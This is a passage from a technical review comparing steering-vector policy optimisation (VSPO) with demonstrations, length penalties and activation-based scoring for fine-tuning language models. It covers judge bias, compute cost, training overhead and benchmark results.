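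Claude rewrote the examples that defined the steering vector and was also the main judge, so its version of expert style shaped both the training and the test. This is less of a problem for the comparison with demonstrations, because those also came from a teacher model. With Qwen3-4B as the judge on MMLU-Pro, VSPO also scored higher than demonstrations for expert style, 73.6 to 52.9. For elementary style, where lower is better, VSPO scored 20.5 and demonstrations 28.3. The bonus baseline's reward included a style score from a language model, so a bias shared by language models should have helped that baseline too.

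### Cost

VSPO needs a large external model only before training. For 200 contrasting pairs, that model has to write at least 400 responses, and a judge has to score them. Zhang and colleagues allowed up to five attempts at each rewrite, so the successful pairs could take as many as 2,000 rewrites and 2,000 scores. Choosing a layer by testing 30 of them with 100 responses each, for example, would take another 3,000 scores.

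Even this pessimistic total of 7,000 calls is about 14% of the 51,200 judge scores that a bonus needs in the earlier example run. This saves a lot of money if the judge is a commercial model such as Claude, and less if the developer runs a small judge on the training hardware.

Demonstrations take fewer resources than either method, because a few hundred examples and a short round of fine-tuning are enough. On MATH they came within 3 points of VSPO on both styles, so a developer who cares mainly about style might reasonably use demonstrations alone. VSPO's extra training would then be worthwhile only if it produced higher accuracy.

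Steering also slows training slightly. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, it reduced the number of tokens processed per second by 6.3% on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and by 11.8% on a vision-language model. Unlike VSPO, their method keeps recomputing its directions. Han and colleagues also recompute theirs, from ten questions at a time, and report a total overhead of about 90 minutes on one GPU for a full training run.

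### Tests by other researchers

The closest independent comparison is about response length. Han and colleagues trained two reasoning models on mathematics, steering every rollout toward short, correct answers and gradually reducing the steering strength to zero. They built the steering vector from the model's own responses by subtracting the activations of the longest wrong answer to each question from those of the shortest correct one. They trained one version with importance weights to correct for the steering and one without. The table shows average changes from the original model on three benchmarks, with accuracy in percentage points.

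| Training | 1.5B model: accuracy | Length | 7B model: accuracy | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length penalty | −3.0 | −53.1% | +3.6 | −9.1% |
| Steering, uncorrected | +2.2 | −32.9% | −2.6 | −23.0% |
| Steering, corrected | +6.5 | −18.4% | +4.9 | −10.8% |

Corrected steering on the larger model was the only steered version to beat the length penalty on both accuracy and response length, and its lead was small. In the other comparisons, one method was more accurate and the other gave shorter responses. Han and colleagues prefer uncorrected steering because it was the only method to meet their targets of making responses at least 20% shorter with only a small loss of accuracy. The length penalty might also have met those targets with a different weight. They don't report accuracy for plain GRPO, so some of the improvement may come from reinforcement learning itself.

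Correcting for the steering with importance weights roughly halved the reduction in length. This supports the earlier argument that the weights weaken the transfer of whatever steering makes common. But when Han and colleagues kept the steering strength constant on the smaller model without the correction, responses became 58% shorter and accuracy fell by 9 points. With the correction, a constant strength did no harm. VSPO also uses constant strengths and no correction, but its groups include unsteered rollouts and rollouts steered the opposite way, which may be why its accuracy did not fall.

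A vector can also be used to score ordinary rollouts without steering them. In the same paper as their fine-tuning runs, Chen and colleagues computed the average difference in activations between correct and incorrect answers before training. During GRPO, they measured how far each wrong rollout's activations pointed in that direction and adjusted its advantage accordingly. A group of only wrong answers normally provides no training signal, but this adjustment ranked the answers within it. Accuracy in mathematics rose by 0.3 to 2.7 percentage points across three models. On programming problems, one model improved, one stayed the same, and Qwen3-4B fell from 37.2% to 35.2%.

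A developer could score expert style in the same way, using the activations instead of an LLM judge. The bonus would take much less compute, but it could only rank the explanations that ordinary sampling produces.
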